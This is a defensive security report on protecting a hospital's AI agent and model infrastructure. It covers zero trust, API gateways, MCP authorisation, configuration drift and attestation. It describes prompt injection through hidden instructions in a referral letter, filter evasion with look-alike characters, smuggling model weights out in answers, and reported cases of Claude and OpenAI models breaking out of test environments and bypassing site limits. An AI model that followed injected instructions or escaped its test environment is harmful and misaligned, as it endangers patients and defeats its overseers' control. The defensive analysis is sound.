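The NIST guideline by Rose and colleagues lists a subverted policy engine first among the threats that remain in a zero trust system. Anyone who can change the engine's rules can approve any connection. At the hospital, the SPIRE server has this power because it can sign a certificate in any name, and the mesh's control plane has it because it can permit any call. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to such components. The hospital should also run both on their own nodes and require a second person to approve changes, partly because urgent exceptions tend to become permanent.

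An attacker can also block access to these components. Sidecars keep their current certificates and rules during an outage, so the services continue to work until the certificates expire. With one-hour certificates renewed halfway through, the hospital has between 30 and 60 minutes before connections start to fail. Five-minute certificates would be much less useful to a thief, but they would leave the staff only a few minutes to repair the server.

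Rose and colleagues also list stolen credentials as a threat, since a thief can do anything the owner is allowed to do. They warn too about encrypted traffic that defenders can't inspect, stored network maps that would help an intruder, and dependence on one supplier's data formats.

The last threat Rose and colleagues describe is that an attacker who lacks permission for a task may trick a software agent that has permission into doing it. They wrote this in 2020 about programs that administer networks, but it describes the hospital's agent well. If a referral letter contains hidden instructions, the agent may follow them with a valid certificate, over a permitted path, using methods that the rules allow.

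### Checking what an agent does

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose a defence for agents hijacked in this way. They work at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, and they designed their system, AEGIS, for the shared supercomputers that scientists use. It has four parts:

1. A **constraint manager** turns the agent's task into a profile of permitted behaviour. The profile covers files, network destinations, data volumes, tools and the exchange of data with other agents. A person can write it, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.
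2. A **monitor** on each node records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts a program. It sends a signed report every second.
3. A central **verifier** compares the reports with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another reads soon afterwards.
4. An **enforcer** responds according to severity. It can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

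Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. It reports what a program does while running, whereas server attestation reports a hash of the program.

AEGIS was tested against four attacks designed for the study. Two hid instructions where the agent would read them, one in a shared data file and the other in a shared temporary folder. The third used a compromised tool, and the fourth used two agents that passed data between them. In a controlled test, the constraints and the comparison across agents caught every attack except the compromised tool. Adding signatures, which are patterns typical of known malicious instructions, caught all four. Simpler defences, such as scanning outgoing data or auditing file access, caught at most two.

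AEGIS's 100% rate means it caught all four attacks in the test. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so they weren't a random sample of all possible attacks. Even if they had been, a system that catches only 47% of attacks would catch all four one time in 20. The result also depends on how detailed the profile is, since a version that checked only file paths caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms, but that test covered only 42 legitimate actions.

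Li and colleagues also ran the complete monitoring system on a real server, where it caught all four attacks in each of three trials. Detection took about half a second, because they started each attack halfway through the one-second interval. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had left, which is a negligible part of a database but enough for an access key or one patient's diagnosis.

The hospital would have to adapt AEGIS to use it. AEGIS stops jobs through Slurm, a scheduler for supercomputers, so somebody would have to connect it to Kubernetes. Its monitor watches calls to the node's kernel, so to monitor the hospital's sandboxed agent, it would have to get its information from gVisor instead.

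A profile could limit the agent to the one patient the nurse asked about, and AEGIS would then detect an attempt to read other patients' files. But AEGIS would find no violation if the hidden instructions only made the agent leave a drug allergy out of that patient's summary, because the agent would still open the right file, call the right services and send a normal amount of text.

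## Placing and configuring the API gateway

A hijacked agent can stay within its permitted connections and still do harm, so the hospital also needs to check the requests, the model's answers and how much each caller uses. It can do this at an API gateway if callers can't bypass the gateway and the gateway doesn't become the easiest place to steal from.

### Where to put the gateway

Chandramouli and Butcher compare three gateway placements in their guideline on APIs. A centralised gateway is one shared component that handles every call, including calls between internal services. In a hybrid arrangement, the shared gateway authenticates callers, limits their request rates and routes their calls, while each application team handles authorisation and validation. In a distributed arrangement, every application has its own gateway, often with one instance beside each running copy of the application,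 as in a service mesh.

| | Centralised | Hybrid | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Easiest, with one place to check | Harder, because two groups enforce the policy | Hard, unless a service mesh manages rules and logs centrally |
| Shared outages | One failure can stop every API | Fewer, because the most error-prone work moves to the applications | Only the load balancer in front is shared |
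| Speed of change | Slow | Faster | Fastest |
| Bypass by an intruder already inside | Possible | Possible | Difficult, because the check happens at the service itself |

With a centralised gateway, a research project that sends thousands of long prompts can slow down the emergency department's requests, and one team's faulty setting can crash the gateway for everyone. The reviews that prevent such mistakes also delay ordinary changes. Chandramouli and Butcher strongly recommend the distributed arrangement to organisations that put security first. But it gives application teams the most work and multiplies policy checks, because each running copy makes its own.

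An intruder in the billing service might bypass a shared gateway by connecting directly to the model server. Chandramouli and Butcher give two remedies. The hospital can set an access rule so that the model server accepts connections only from the gateway, or the gateway can attach a proof to each request, such as a signed token, which the model server checks before it answers.

An administrator can accidentally undo the access rule by adding one broad exception, but the proof would still work. The proof has to expire quickly and apply to only one request, or an intruder could copy and reuse it. The hospital can use both the rule and the proof, but neither helps if an intruder takes over the gateway.

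A hybrid arrangement suits the hospital best. A shared model gateway can authenticate callers and count their usage, while the service mesh's sidecars authorise calls to the records and other services. Usage is difficult to count across separate gateways. If 20 gateways each allowed a caller 60 requests a minute, that caller could make 1,200 a minute in total unless the gateways shared a counter.

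### One request to the hospital's model

Every API call has at least two identities, that of the calling software and that of its user. When a nurse asks the agent to summarise a referral letter and the agent calls the model, the agent's certificate identifies the software and a short-lived token issued to the nurse identifies the user. A nightly job has no human user, so Chandramouli and Butcher recommend giving it a service account as its user identity. Otherwise the gateway would need an exception for requests without a user, and an attacker could exploit that exception.

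The gateway checks the request in this order:

1. **Authenticate.** It verifies the agent's certificate, then the signature and expiry date of the nurse's token.
2. **Authorise.** It checks that the agent may call this model and that the nurse may use it. The records service has already checked whether the nurse may see this patient.
3. **Validate.** It compares the request with the API's schema, a definition of the permitted fields and values. For example, the request must name a model, contain a prompt and ask for no more than 1,000 tokens.

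Validation comes last because its error messages can reveal information. Suppose the hospital is secretly testing a new psychiatric model, and somebody without permission requests 5,000 tokens from it. If the gateway validated first, it might return an error giving the model's limit of 1,000, which would confirm that the model exists. Chandramouli and Butcher also recommend returning the same "forbidden" error whether a resource is off limits or doesn't exist.

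Some general filters can run before authentication, including request size limits, protection against traffic floods, and a web application firewall, which looks for the patterns of known attacks. These filters protect the login system from overload, and their errors reveal little because the filters have no information about the hospital's models or patients. The firewall can recognise a typical attempt to insert commands into a database, but it can't enforce the 1,000-token limit and often misses new attacks.

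### Limits counted in tokens

Ordinary gateways limit the number of requests. This works poorly for language models because one request may produce ten tokens and another ten thousand. Long prompts also use computing time, even if the answer is a single word. A model gateway therefore needs to count input and output tokens as well as requests.

The gateway can't count the tokens in an answer until the model has generated it. A common solution is to reserve the maximum and return the unused tokens afterward. If an agent requests up to 1,000 tokens and the model produces 300, the gateway deducts 1,000 from the agent's allowance at the start and returns 700 at the end.

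A limit that sounds strict can still permit heavy use. Suppose the hospital allows each key 60 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 output tokens each:

60 × 1,000 × 60 × 24 = 86.4 million tokens a day

If each of the hospital's 20 servers produces 2,000 tokens per second, the cluster produces 3.456 billion tokens a day. Forty internal services, each with its own key, could therefore use all of it without exceeding the limit. With an outside provider that charges $10 per million output tokens, a thief with one stolen key could run up a bill of $864 a day.

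Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish rate limits from quotas. A rate limit keeps one caller from crowding out others over a short period, such as one or five minutes, and can be approximate. A quota caps total use over a longer period, such as a month, and must be exact. The hospital needs both, and it should apply them to each user. The agent works for hundreds of nurses, so if the limits applied only to the agent's key, someone who stole one nurse's account could use up everyone's allowance.

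### Copying a model through its answers

Somebody who can't steal a model's weights can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. Alpaca learned to follow instructions in a similar way, though it didn't gain the larger model's knowledge. At 60 requests a minute, collecting 52,000 answers takes less than 15 hours.

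The hospital's fine-tuned model is easier to copy than most because its base model is public, so a thief needs only enough answers to imitate what the fine-tuning added. The rate limit would hardly slow the thief down, but a daily quota would. A nurse who requests 40 summaries a day, each 300 tokens long, uses 12,000 tokens. A daily quota of 50,000 tokens would not restrict the nurse, but a thief using the nurse's account would need 312 days to collect 52,000 answers of the same length.

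A thief can get around per-account limits by spreading queries over many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Few per-account limits would stop that, because the average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account. To find such a campaign, a provider must look across accounts for similar prompts and shared payment details or network addresses. The hospital has an easier task because it issues every account itself.

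Rate limits also slow down an intruder who has taken over the model server and hides pieces of the weights in its answers. At four bytes per token, 86.4 million tokens a day is about 346 MB, so sending out 140 GB of weights through one key would take over a year, but a 400 MB fine-tuning adapter would take only a little over a day.

### Scanning free text

A schema can require the prompt to be text of a certain length, but it can't determine whether the text is harmless. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore recommend scanning the content of generative AI requests and responses (REC-API-22). Scanning tools may use word lists, statistical methods or another AI model to estimate the risk that a response contains sensitive information, and block the response if necessary. The guideline also extends scanning to behaviour over a whole session, since an attacker can spread a harmful request over several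 innocent-looking messages.

Standard scanners look for personal data, but every legitimate summary in a hospital contains a name and a diagnosis, so a scanner that blocked them would make the system useless. A more specific rule would work better. If the nurse asked about one patient, the gateway could block any answer that contains another patient's record number.

Models usually stream their answers a few words at a time so that users don't have to wait for the end, which makes scanning harder. At 50 tokens per second, a gateway that scanned all of a 1,000-token answer before releasing it would make the nurse wait 20 seconds. The gateway can instead hold back 50 tokens at a time, which adds about a second. Each scan should include the end of the previous piece, in case a record number is split between the two. If the scanner detects a problem halfway through, the gateway can block the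 rest of the answer, but the nurse's computer already has the beginning.

Timeouts need adjusting too. For ordinary APIs, Chandramouli and Butcher suggest a limit slightly longer than the operation should take, such as six seconds for a five-second operation. A long answer from a model can take minutes, so the gateway should limit the gap between tokens as well as the total time.

### How well the filters work

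Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that filters stop most casual attacks but not persistent attackers. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that scan prompts and answers for dangerous content. The classifiers cut the share of simulated attacks that succeeded from more than half to less than one in 20. In a public challenge soon afterwards, one participant still found a single method that worked on all the forbidden questions.

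Other filters did worse in tests by researchers at Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard, also in 2025. The researchers tested six filters, including products from Microsoft and Meta. They disguised attacks with changes such as invisible or look-alike characters, and some of these tricks worked every time against a particular filter. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences, some of them filters. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them in over 90% of attempts, although the original tests had mostly found very low success rates for attacks. A product's advertised detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who can keep trying.

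Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose the hospital's gateway handles 50,000 prompts a day and five are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts will raise about 505 alarms a day, 500 of them false. Staff will soon stop reading the alarms. The hospital could block only the prompts with high risk scores and check the other flagged prompts for repeated attempts by the same user.

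In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer system that costs much less to run. It uses signals from inside the model to screen every exchange, and sends only suspicious ones to a more thorough classifier. An ordinary gateway can't do this because it receives only text. The hospital runs its own model, so it could build a similar check into the inference server.

### Gateways for agents and tools

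The model gateway covers the agent's calls to the model, but the agent also calls tools, such as one that reads patient summaries. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client inside the agent calls them. A tool gateway between the two can control which agent may use which tool and on whose behalf.

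Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. An MCP server can therefore comply with the standard and accept calls from anybody, so the hospital has to make authorisation compulsory itself. The specification's method for servers on a network builds on OAuth, the standard behind "log in with" buttons on websites. For the nurse and the agent, it works as follows:

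1. The client calls the records server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to the authorisation server that issues its tokens. It should also list the permissions, called scopes, that the call requires.
2. The client sends the nurse to the authorisation server, where the nurse logs in and approves the request.
3. The client receives a one-time code. If the reply names its issuer, the client checks that this is the authorisation server it chose.
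4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It names the records server as the intended recipient and proves that it started the login, so a thief can't use an intercepted code.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the records server checks that the token was issued for that server.

The resulting delegated credential lets the agent act for this nurse at the records server with these permissions. If the agent sends the token to the letter-scanning tool by mistake, the tool's maker could replay it at the records server, but not at any other server that checks the token's intended recipient. Because of this replay risk, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens. It also forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token to another API, so a tool gateway that acts as an MCP server towards the agent must get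 a separate token for each service behind it.

Separate logins for every tool become tedious, and people who see many consent screens tend to click through them. In June 2026 the Model Context Protocol project declared stable an extension that moves access decisions to the organisation's central login system. When the nurse logs in, the client receives a signed statement of the nurse's identity, which it can exchange for tokens to any tool server that the administrators permit for the nurse's group. Okta was the first login provider to support the extension. *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, by Posta, Pathan and Kobler, describes the same method in a tool gateway. The hospital could then remove a departing nurse's access in one place. However, tokens already issued would work until they expired, and the central login system would become an even more valuable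 target for attackers.

The July revision also makes permissions for individual tools easier to enforce. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now copy the method and tool names from the body of a request into its headers, the short labels at the top. The gateway can therefore allow the agent to call "read_summary" and block it from calling "export_records" without reading the patient data in the body.

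However, an attacker could put "read_summary" in the header and "export_records" in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that reads the body to reject such a mismatch. Servers that follow older versions of the standard don't make this check, so the proposal that introduced the new headers advises gateways to reject requests that use those versions. The proposal also warns developers not to copy sensitive values into headers, where proxies and logs can expose them, so a patient's record number should appear only in the body.

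Two other rules can cause trouble. If a tool needs a permission that the token lacks, the client should request a new token with the old permissions plus the new one. An agent that works all day can collect far more access than its current task requires. The hospital can limit this by giving each task a fresh token. If a tool's streamed answer breaks off, the client must resend the request as a new one. A tool that books appointments should recognise repeats, or it could book a patient twice when a connection drops.

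*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that the MCP revision mostly clarifies how established OAuth practice applies to agents, so the hospital can probably use its existing login system. But OAuth checks only whether a call is allowed, so it won't stop a hijacked agent from misusing a permitted tool. For tools that can do serious harm, such as one that changes a prescription, the gateway can require the nurse to confirm each call.

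### The gateway as a target

A model gateway holds providers' access keys and reads every prompt and answer unencrypted. Someone who takes it over can copy patients' data, spend the hospital's money and switch off the checks. An attacker may not need to control the gateway to misuse it. Chandramouli and Butcher warn of the "confused deputy", a trusted component that one caller tricks into using another caller's credentials.

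Attackers already look for these gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy servers run by Wiz recorded live attacks, including attempts to steal credentials. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon's decoys detected a campaign that used an open-source AI tool to search exposed AI applications for keys.

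Gateway products have had several flaws that attackers could exploit. In March 2025, Wiz disclosed flaws in Ingress NGINX, which handled incoming web traffic for many Kubernetes clusters. The worst, CVE-2025-1974, had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It allowed an intruder on the cluster's internal network to run code in the gateway without logging in and, with default settings, read the secrets of the entire cluster.

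LiteLLM, the model gateway whose packages attackers compromised in March and October 2026, also had serious flaws in its own code. One, CVE-2026-42208, was in the code that checks callers' keys. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that the gateway inserted the caller's key directly into a database query. An attacker could send database commands in place of a key, and the gateway would run them before deciding whether to admit the caller. Authenticating callers first, as NIST recommends, does not protect against a flaw in the authentication code. A web application firewall in front of the gateway might have recognised the commands if it inspected the header that contains the key.

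LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. A lock file that pinned version 1.82.6 would have kept out the March malware but also kept this flaw in place until someone updated the file.

The hospital would have had little time to do so. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the first attacks came 36 hours after a public database listed the flaw. The attackers directly targeted the tables containing API keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. The security company Sysdig, which observed the attacks, found no evidence that anyone had used stolen keys.

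*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that nearly one in ten were poorly configured, either accepting a default master key or requiring no login. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) gives the exact count as 294 of 3,074.

Wiz also found two new flaws. CVE-2026-59822 let an attacker open a valid session with the gateway's MCP interface using any made-up token. CVE-2026-59821 let a logged-in attacker run code with full control of the gateway, through a feature that lets customers write their own content filters. The attacker could log in with the default master key. In Wiz's tests, an attacker who ran code this way could then reach the owner's cloud account.

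More flaws followed in October. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) names CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026), published the same day, says users should install the patch immediately.

LiteLLM gets much of this attention because it is popular, so a less common gateway isn't necessarily safer. Whichever product it chooses, the hospital should generate its own administrator key, keep the gateway off the public internet, turn off features it doesn't use and be able to install an urgent fix within a day.

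### Keeping keys and prompts out of the gateway

The hospital can reduce what an intruder would find in the gateway. The big cloud platforms let a program exchange its workload identity for a temporary credential, so the gateway doesn't have to store a permanent key. If a provider accepts only permanent keys, the hospital can follow Chandramouli and Butcher's advice to run a separate gateway for each application. For example, if the hospital also uses a commercial model to translate public leaflets, an intruder in the leaflet gateway would find one key and no patient data.

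Prompts are harder to protect. The hospital made the agent's encrypted connection end inside the model server's protected memory. An ordinary gateway between the agent and the server would decrypt the prompts, and if it ran in an ordinary virtual machine, the provider's administrators could read them. The simplest remedy is to run the gateway in a confidential virtual machine and release its certificate's private key only after attestation. This stops the provider from reading the prompts, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the gateway software can still read everything that passes through it.

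The agent can instead encrypt each prompt so that only a verified model server can decrypt it, much as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The gateway can then read the two identities and the size of the request, but not the text. It can still authenticate callers and limit their requests, but it can't scan the content or count the tokens exactly.

For patient data, the hospital should therefore split the work. The outer gateway can handle identities and request rates, while a small filter inside the model server's confidential virtual machine validates the decrypted prompt, scans the text and reports the token count to the gateway. The filter needs no provider keys or internet connection. If the hospital includes the filter and its rules in the measured node image, a server with altered rules will fail attestation. Each legitimate rule change requires a new image and a new reference value,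 so the release team has to plan for frequent updates.

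## Finding and correcting configuration drift

The hospital's protection now depends on hundreds of settings, such as the 70 permitted network paths, the token quotas at the gateway and the reference values in the key broker. Somebody approved each setting, but people and programs keep changing the system. The hospital has to notice when the running configuration no longer matches the approved one and decide which is wrong.

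### How drift arises

Engineers often cause drift while solving a real problem. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes three typical situations from interviews with a major cloud provider. During an outage, engineers change live settings directly because editing the approved files takes too long. They also try out values by hand to improve performance, and switch on extra logging to trace a fault. The drift remains unless someone records the useful changes and undoes the rest. At the hospital, a forgotten debugging log could keep writing patients' prompts to an unencrypted disk.

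Exceptions can outlast their purpose. For example, the hospital might let the agent reach a supplier's address for a two-week migration and never close the route.

Automatic updates can cause drift by introducing new defaults, such as an extra open port. *RIVA* (2026) also lists automated scaling and faults in a cloud provider's interface as causes. A faulty interface can create a resource with a missing or wrong setting and report no error, so the running system differs from the approved one from the first day.

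Clusters also drift apart. If the hospital tries out changes in a small test cluster, an administrator may correct a rule there and forget to correct it in the main cluster. Identical configuration files can also have different effects. A network rule that blocks traffic in the test cluster does nothing in the main one if the main cluster's network plug-in doesn't support such rules.

### How common misconfiguration is

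Much software is misconfigured before the hospital installs it. Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Job*, installed 287 open-source Kubernetes applications one at a time in an empty cluster and compared what each one declared with what it did. They found 634 network misconfigurations, and 90% of the applications had at least one. The most common problem, found in 241 applications, was a lack of active network rules. Only 39% of the applications that organisations had packaged for their own use had a misconfiguration, but every application packaged for others had at least one. Packages for others tend to have many features switched on so that they work for everybody.

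Few misconfigurations are severe. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) ran three scanners on 10,000 public configuration files and found 14,375 distinct problems, but rated only about 220 (1.54%) as severe. They also compared early and stable versions of 73 projects. By the stable versions, developers had fixed 72 of the 336 early problems and added 21 new ones. They fixed 55% of the problems with resource limits and health checks, which can cause visible failures, but only 16% of those with access and privileges. These versions came from two package collections that their maintainers closed in 2020, so the comparison reflects older habits.

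Many configuration mistakes follow known patterns. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) sorts 719 defects from 185 open-source projects into 15 categories. A checking tool based on them found 26 more defects that the projects' developers confirmed.

Insecure defaults are also a problem in AI services. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 language-model services on the public internet in April 2025, over 40% of them without encryption. Nearly half ran Ollama, a popular program for serving models, which doesn't require a login by default. In a sample of 384 Ollama servers, 80% answered requests without a login. The total overstates the number of careless owners, since one domain accounted for 6,206 services on two network addresses.

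*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested public MCP servers and found that 91.8% had no OAuth login. About 42% of the servers disappeared between two scans about 72 hours apart, so a yearly inventory would miss many of them. Such scans reach only servers that public search engines have indexed, which *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own results. These figures would therefore not include the hospital's internal servers.

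### Declaring the configuration in a repository

The usual remedy is to keep the approved configuration as files in a version-controlled repository and have a program apply them continuously. *GitOps for Capture the Flag Platforms* (2026) describes this practice, known as GitOps. The hospital's starting point can be the policy inventory that NSA includes in its discovery phase. The cycle then works as follows:

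1. An engineer proposes a change to the files, and a second person approves it.
2. A program in the cluster fetches the approved files every few minutes.
3. It compares them with the live settings, field by field.
4. If they differ, it restores the approved setting or raises an alarm.

Kubernetes alone would keep enforcing an unauthorised edit. GitOps software can reverse the edit the next time it compares the cluster with the configuration in Git, but an administrator has to enable this. By default, Argo CD, a widely used GitOps program, reports manual changes without reversing them.

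Reconciliation covers only what the files declare. If an intruder creates a new administrator account, the program may ignore it because no file mentions it. Yang, Guan and colleagues describe the same gap in Terraform, the leading tool for declaring cloud resources. Terraform detects changes to the resources it manages but can't discover others. The hospital's files don't cover the provider's firmware.

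Automatic correction can also undo a fix the hospital needs. Suppose an engineer raises a memory limit at 3 a.m. to stop the records service from crashing. Five minutes later the program restores the old limit and the crashes resume. The hospital should let engineers pause reconciliation for one service, and the pause should end automatically after, say, four hours. If the engineer hasn't had the fix approved by then, the program will undo it.

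NSync, built by Yang, Guan and colleagues, proposes edits to the configuration files to match changes made in the cloud. It reads the cloud provider's log of every change and uses a language model to infer what the engineer intended. In 372 test cases, it produced a correct edit on the first attempt 80% of the time, and at least once in three attempts 97% of the time. Somebody still has to review each edit, because otherwise an intruder's change could become part of the approved configuration.

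The repository becomes a target because the cluster automatically applies whatever is in it. Requiring two people to approve changes helps only if it is hard for an attacker to steal both accounts, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

### Replacing machines instead of changing them

An immutable image is a system image that staff never modify after building it. The hospital makes the system disk read-only and turns off remote login and package installation. To change anything, staff build a new image, start a new node from it and delete the old one. This prevents servers from gradually becoming different, as happens when people repair 20 of them individually.

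The kernel can also enforce the rule. In dstack-capsule, the system that lets pods share a confidential virtual machine, Yang and colleagues use a tree of hashes that covers every block of the system disk. The kernel checks each block it reads, and the start-up measurement includes the tree's top hash. If an intruder alters a program on the disk, the check fails and the kernel refuses to load the program.

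An immutable image doesn't control what a node receives from elsewhere, such as network rules from the API server or files on attached storage. It also doesn't stop malicious code that runs only in memory. A mistake in the image spreads to every server that uses it.

### Checking every change against rules

A policy check compares each proposed change with written rules. The hospital's rules might forbid containers with full control of their node, require a default-deny network rule in every namespace, and reject any exception without an expiry date. The check should run in the repository, where the engineer gets a quick answer, and again at the cluster's admission control, which also covers changes that bypass the repository.

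Such checks read what a file declares, which may differ from what the program does. Bufalino and colleagues cite Apache Flink, a data-processing program. Its configuration declared ports 6121, 6123 and 8081, but the running program didn't listen on 6121 and had opened port 43271. Kubernetes treats declared ports as documentation and doesn't enforce them. An administrator who wrote network rules from the file would permit a port that the program never uses, and an attacker inside the container could listen on that port for misdirected traffic.

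When Bufalino and colleagues tested the 101 applications that came with ready-made network rules, 18 still had misconfigured ports that other pods could reach. The hospital can find such ports with the same method. It would start the application in an empty cluster, list its open ports, restart it and list them again, then compare both lists with the file. If a port changes between the two runs, the program picks it at random.

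A policy check also misses violations that predate the rule, unless the hospital regularly runs it on the whole cluster. The first full run may produce thousands of findings. Language models can help correct them, but they need guidance. In tests by Ghorab and colleagues, GPT-5.4 corrected 44% of faulty files when it received only the file, and 91% when it also received the type of problem and an explanation. It also introduced 392 new misconfigurations. A program that enforced the official Kubernetes format raised the success rate to 98.6% and cut the new misconfigurations to 79. A correction counted as successful if the file was valid and the scanners found no more problems, so it could still break the application.

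### Scanning live permissions

A scan of live permissions starts from the running cluster, so it can find an administrator account that is missing from the configuration files. In Kubernetes, a program has the combined permissions of every role assigned to its service account or to a group that account belongs to. A billing service might have a harmless role of its own but also belong to a group that can read every stored password.

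Every night, the hospital can run a scan that exports all roles and assignments, calculates what each account can do, and compares the result with the approved list. The scan then uses the API server's log to find permissions that no account has used for 90 days. These are candidates for removal, though the yearly billing job may need one of them.

A nightly scan misses a permission that an intruder grants at noon and removes ten minutes later. The API server's log would show both changes, so the hospital should raise an immediate alarm for any new administrator role. A Kubernetes scan also doesn't cover permissions in other systems, such as the records database, the cloud account and the login system that issues tokens for the agent's tools, and it can't detect the agent misusing a permission that it legitimately holds.

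### Test environments with an unnoticed internet connection

Comparing the live system with a record fails if the record is wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case, which led to Claude models breaking into real systems during security tests. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had resulted in a misconfiguration that left the machines online without either company knowing.

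On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began to look for such cases. A search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April. In September Anthropic reported a fourth, from January, in an environment from the same partner. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that were also online. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. At least one environment had therefore been online for about six months before anybody noticed.

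According to the July report, both companies could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them, or reviewed the network records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic concluded in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to run security tests without internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's interface, and verify these restrictions before every evaluation. It also built a monitor that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model unexpectedly gets internet access. While reviewing its tests, Anthropic found more misconfigured environments, though none had led to a break-in outside them.

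In October Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It did so because of a separate problem with Claude's behaviour on real websites, including the government sites mentioned in Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). The change should also make drift easier to detect, because if no evaluation may use the live web, any connection to it is an error.

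The hospital's test cluster could have the same weakness, since people tend to guard a system less carefully when it holds only synthetic records. An agent in that cluster can reach outside systems if the egress rules are missing. The hospital should apply the main cluster's egress rules there and, before each test, try to reach an outside address from the test cluster. If the attempt succeeds, the test should not start.

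### Repeating attestation

The hospital can also ask its servers for new attestation evidence at regular intervals. If a change is equally likely at any moment, then:

average delay before detection = interval ÷ 2

With a check every six hours, a change that alters a measured value goes unseen for three hours on average and six at most.

| Interval | Average delay | Longest delay | Checks per day for 20 servers |
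|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 20 |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 80 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 480 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5,760 |

Frequent checks are affordable. Even if one took ten seconds, hourly checks would occupy each server for only four minutes a day.

A check cannot detect a change that alters no measured value, however often it runs. For example, if it doesn't measure a cluster's network rules, it will miss a port that an engineer opens in them. Suppose a hospital has ten unauthorised changes a year, and four of them alter a measured value. Checking every hour instead of every six hours would reveal those four sooner but would still miss the other six.

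On a running server, repeated attestation detects only what the server measures after start-up, such as each new program file if the hospital has turned on the Linux feature that measures them. Software can't remove a hash from the register, so the next check would still reveal a malicious program that was measured, ran for ten minutes and deleted itself. The nightly permission scan could miss it. Repeated checks also catch servers whose firmware was acceptable last week but has since been found to have a flaw.

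A server that fails a check still has the model key in its memory, so the hospital has to stop renewing the server's certificate, move its work elsewhere and shut it down.

### Keeping the reference values current

Attestation fails after a legitimate update too, unless somebody has added the new reference values in time. Suppose the hospital and its provider update five components across the 20 servers: the processor's security firmware, the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel, the GPU driver and the GPU's firmware. During the update, each server may have the old or the new version of each component:

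2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations

A verifier must accept all 32 combinations of component versions, or some healthy servers will fail. If one component has a third version in use, the number rises to 48. The verifier can instead keep a separate list for each component, which takes only ten values in total. But it then accepts all 32 combinations, including some that nobody has tested together.

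The people who maintain the list often don't control the updates. The provider may install new processor firmware, and the hospital may not find out until a model server restarts and the broker withholds its key. With one update a month, 20 servers go through 240 expected changes a year, perhaps without any attacks, so staff learn that a failed check almost always means the list is outdated.

Operators therefore loosen the check to keep the service running. They may accept any version with a valid signature, ignore the component that fails most often, or turn refusals into warnings. They may also add new values without deleting old ones, because deleting a value can stop a server, while keeping it causes no visible trouble. An attacker could then install an old kernel with a known flaw and still pass the check.

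The hospital can reduce the number of combinations instead. If it puts the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel and the GPU driver into one image and replaces them together, only three parts vary independently, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For the processor's firmware, it can rely on the minimum version in the broker's policy rather than a list of exact values. This loosens the check, which is reasonable as long as somebody keeps the minimum up to date.

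The release team can then handle each new image in five steps:

1. Build the image twice from the same source, on separate machines, and confirm that the measurements match.
2. Add the new reference values with a second person's approval, and give the old ones an expiry date.
3. Start one server from the new image and check that it passes attestation and answers test prompts correctly.
4. Replace the other servers in small groups.
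5. Delete the old values once the last server has changed over.

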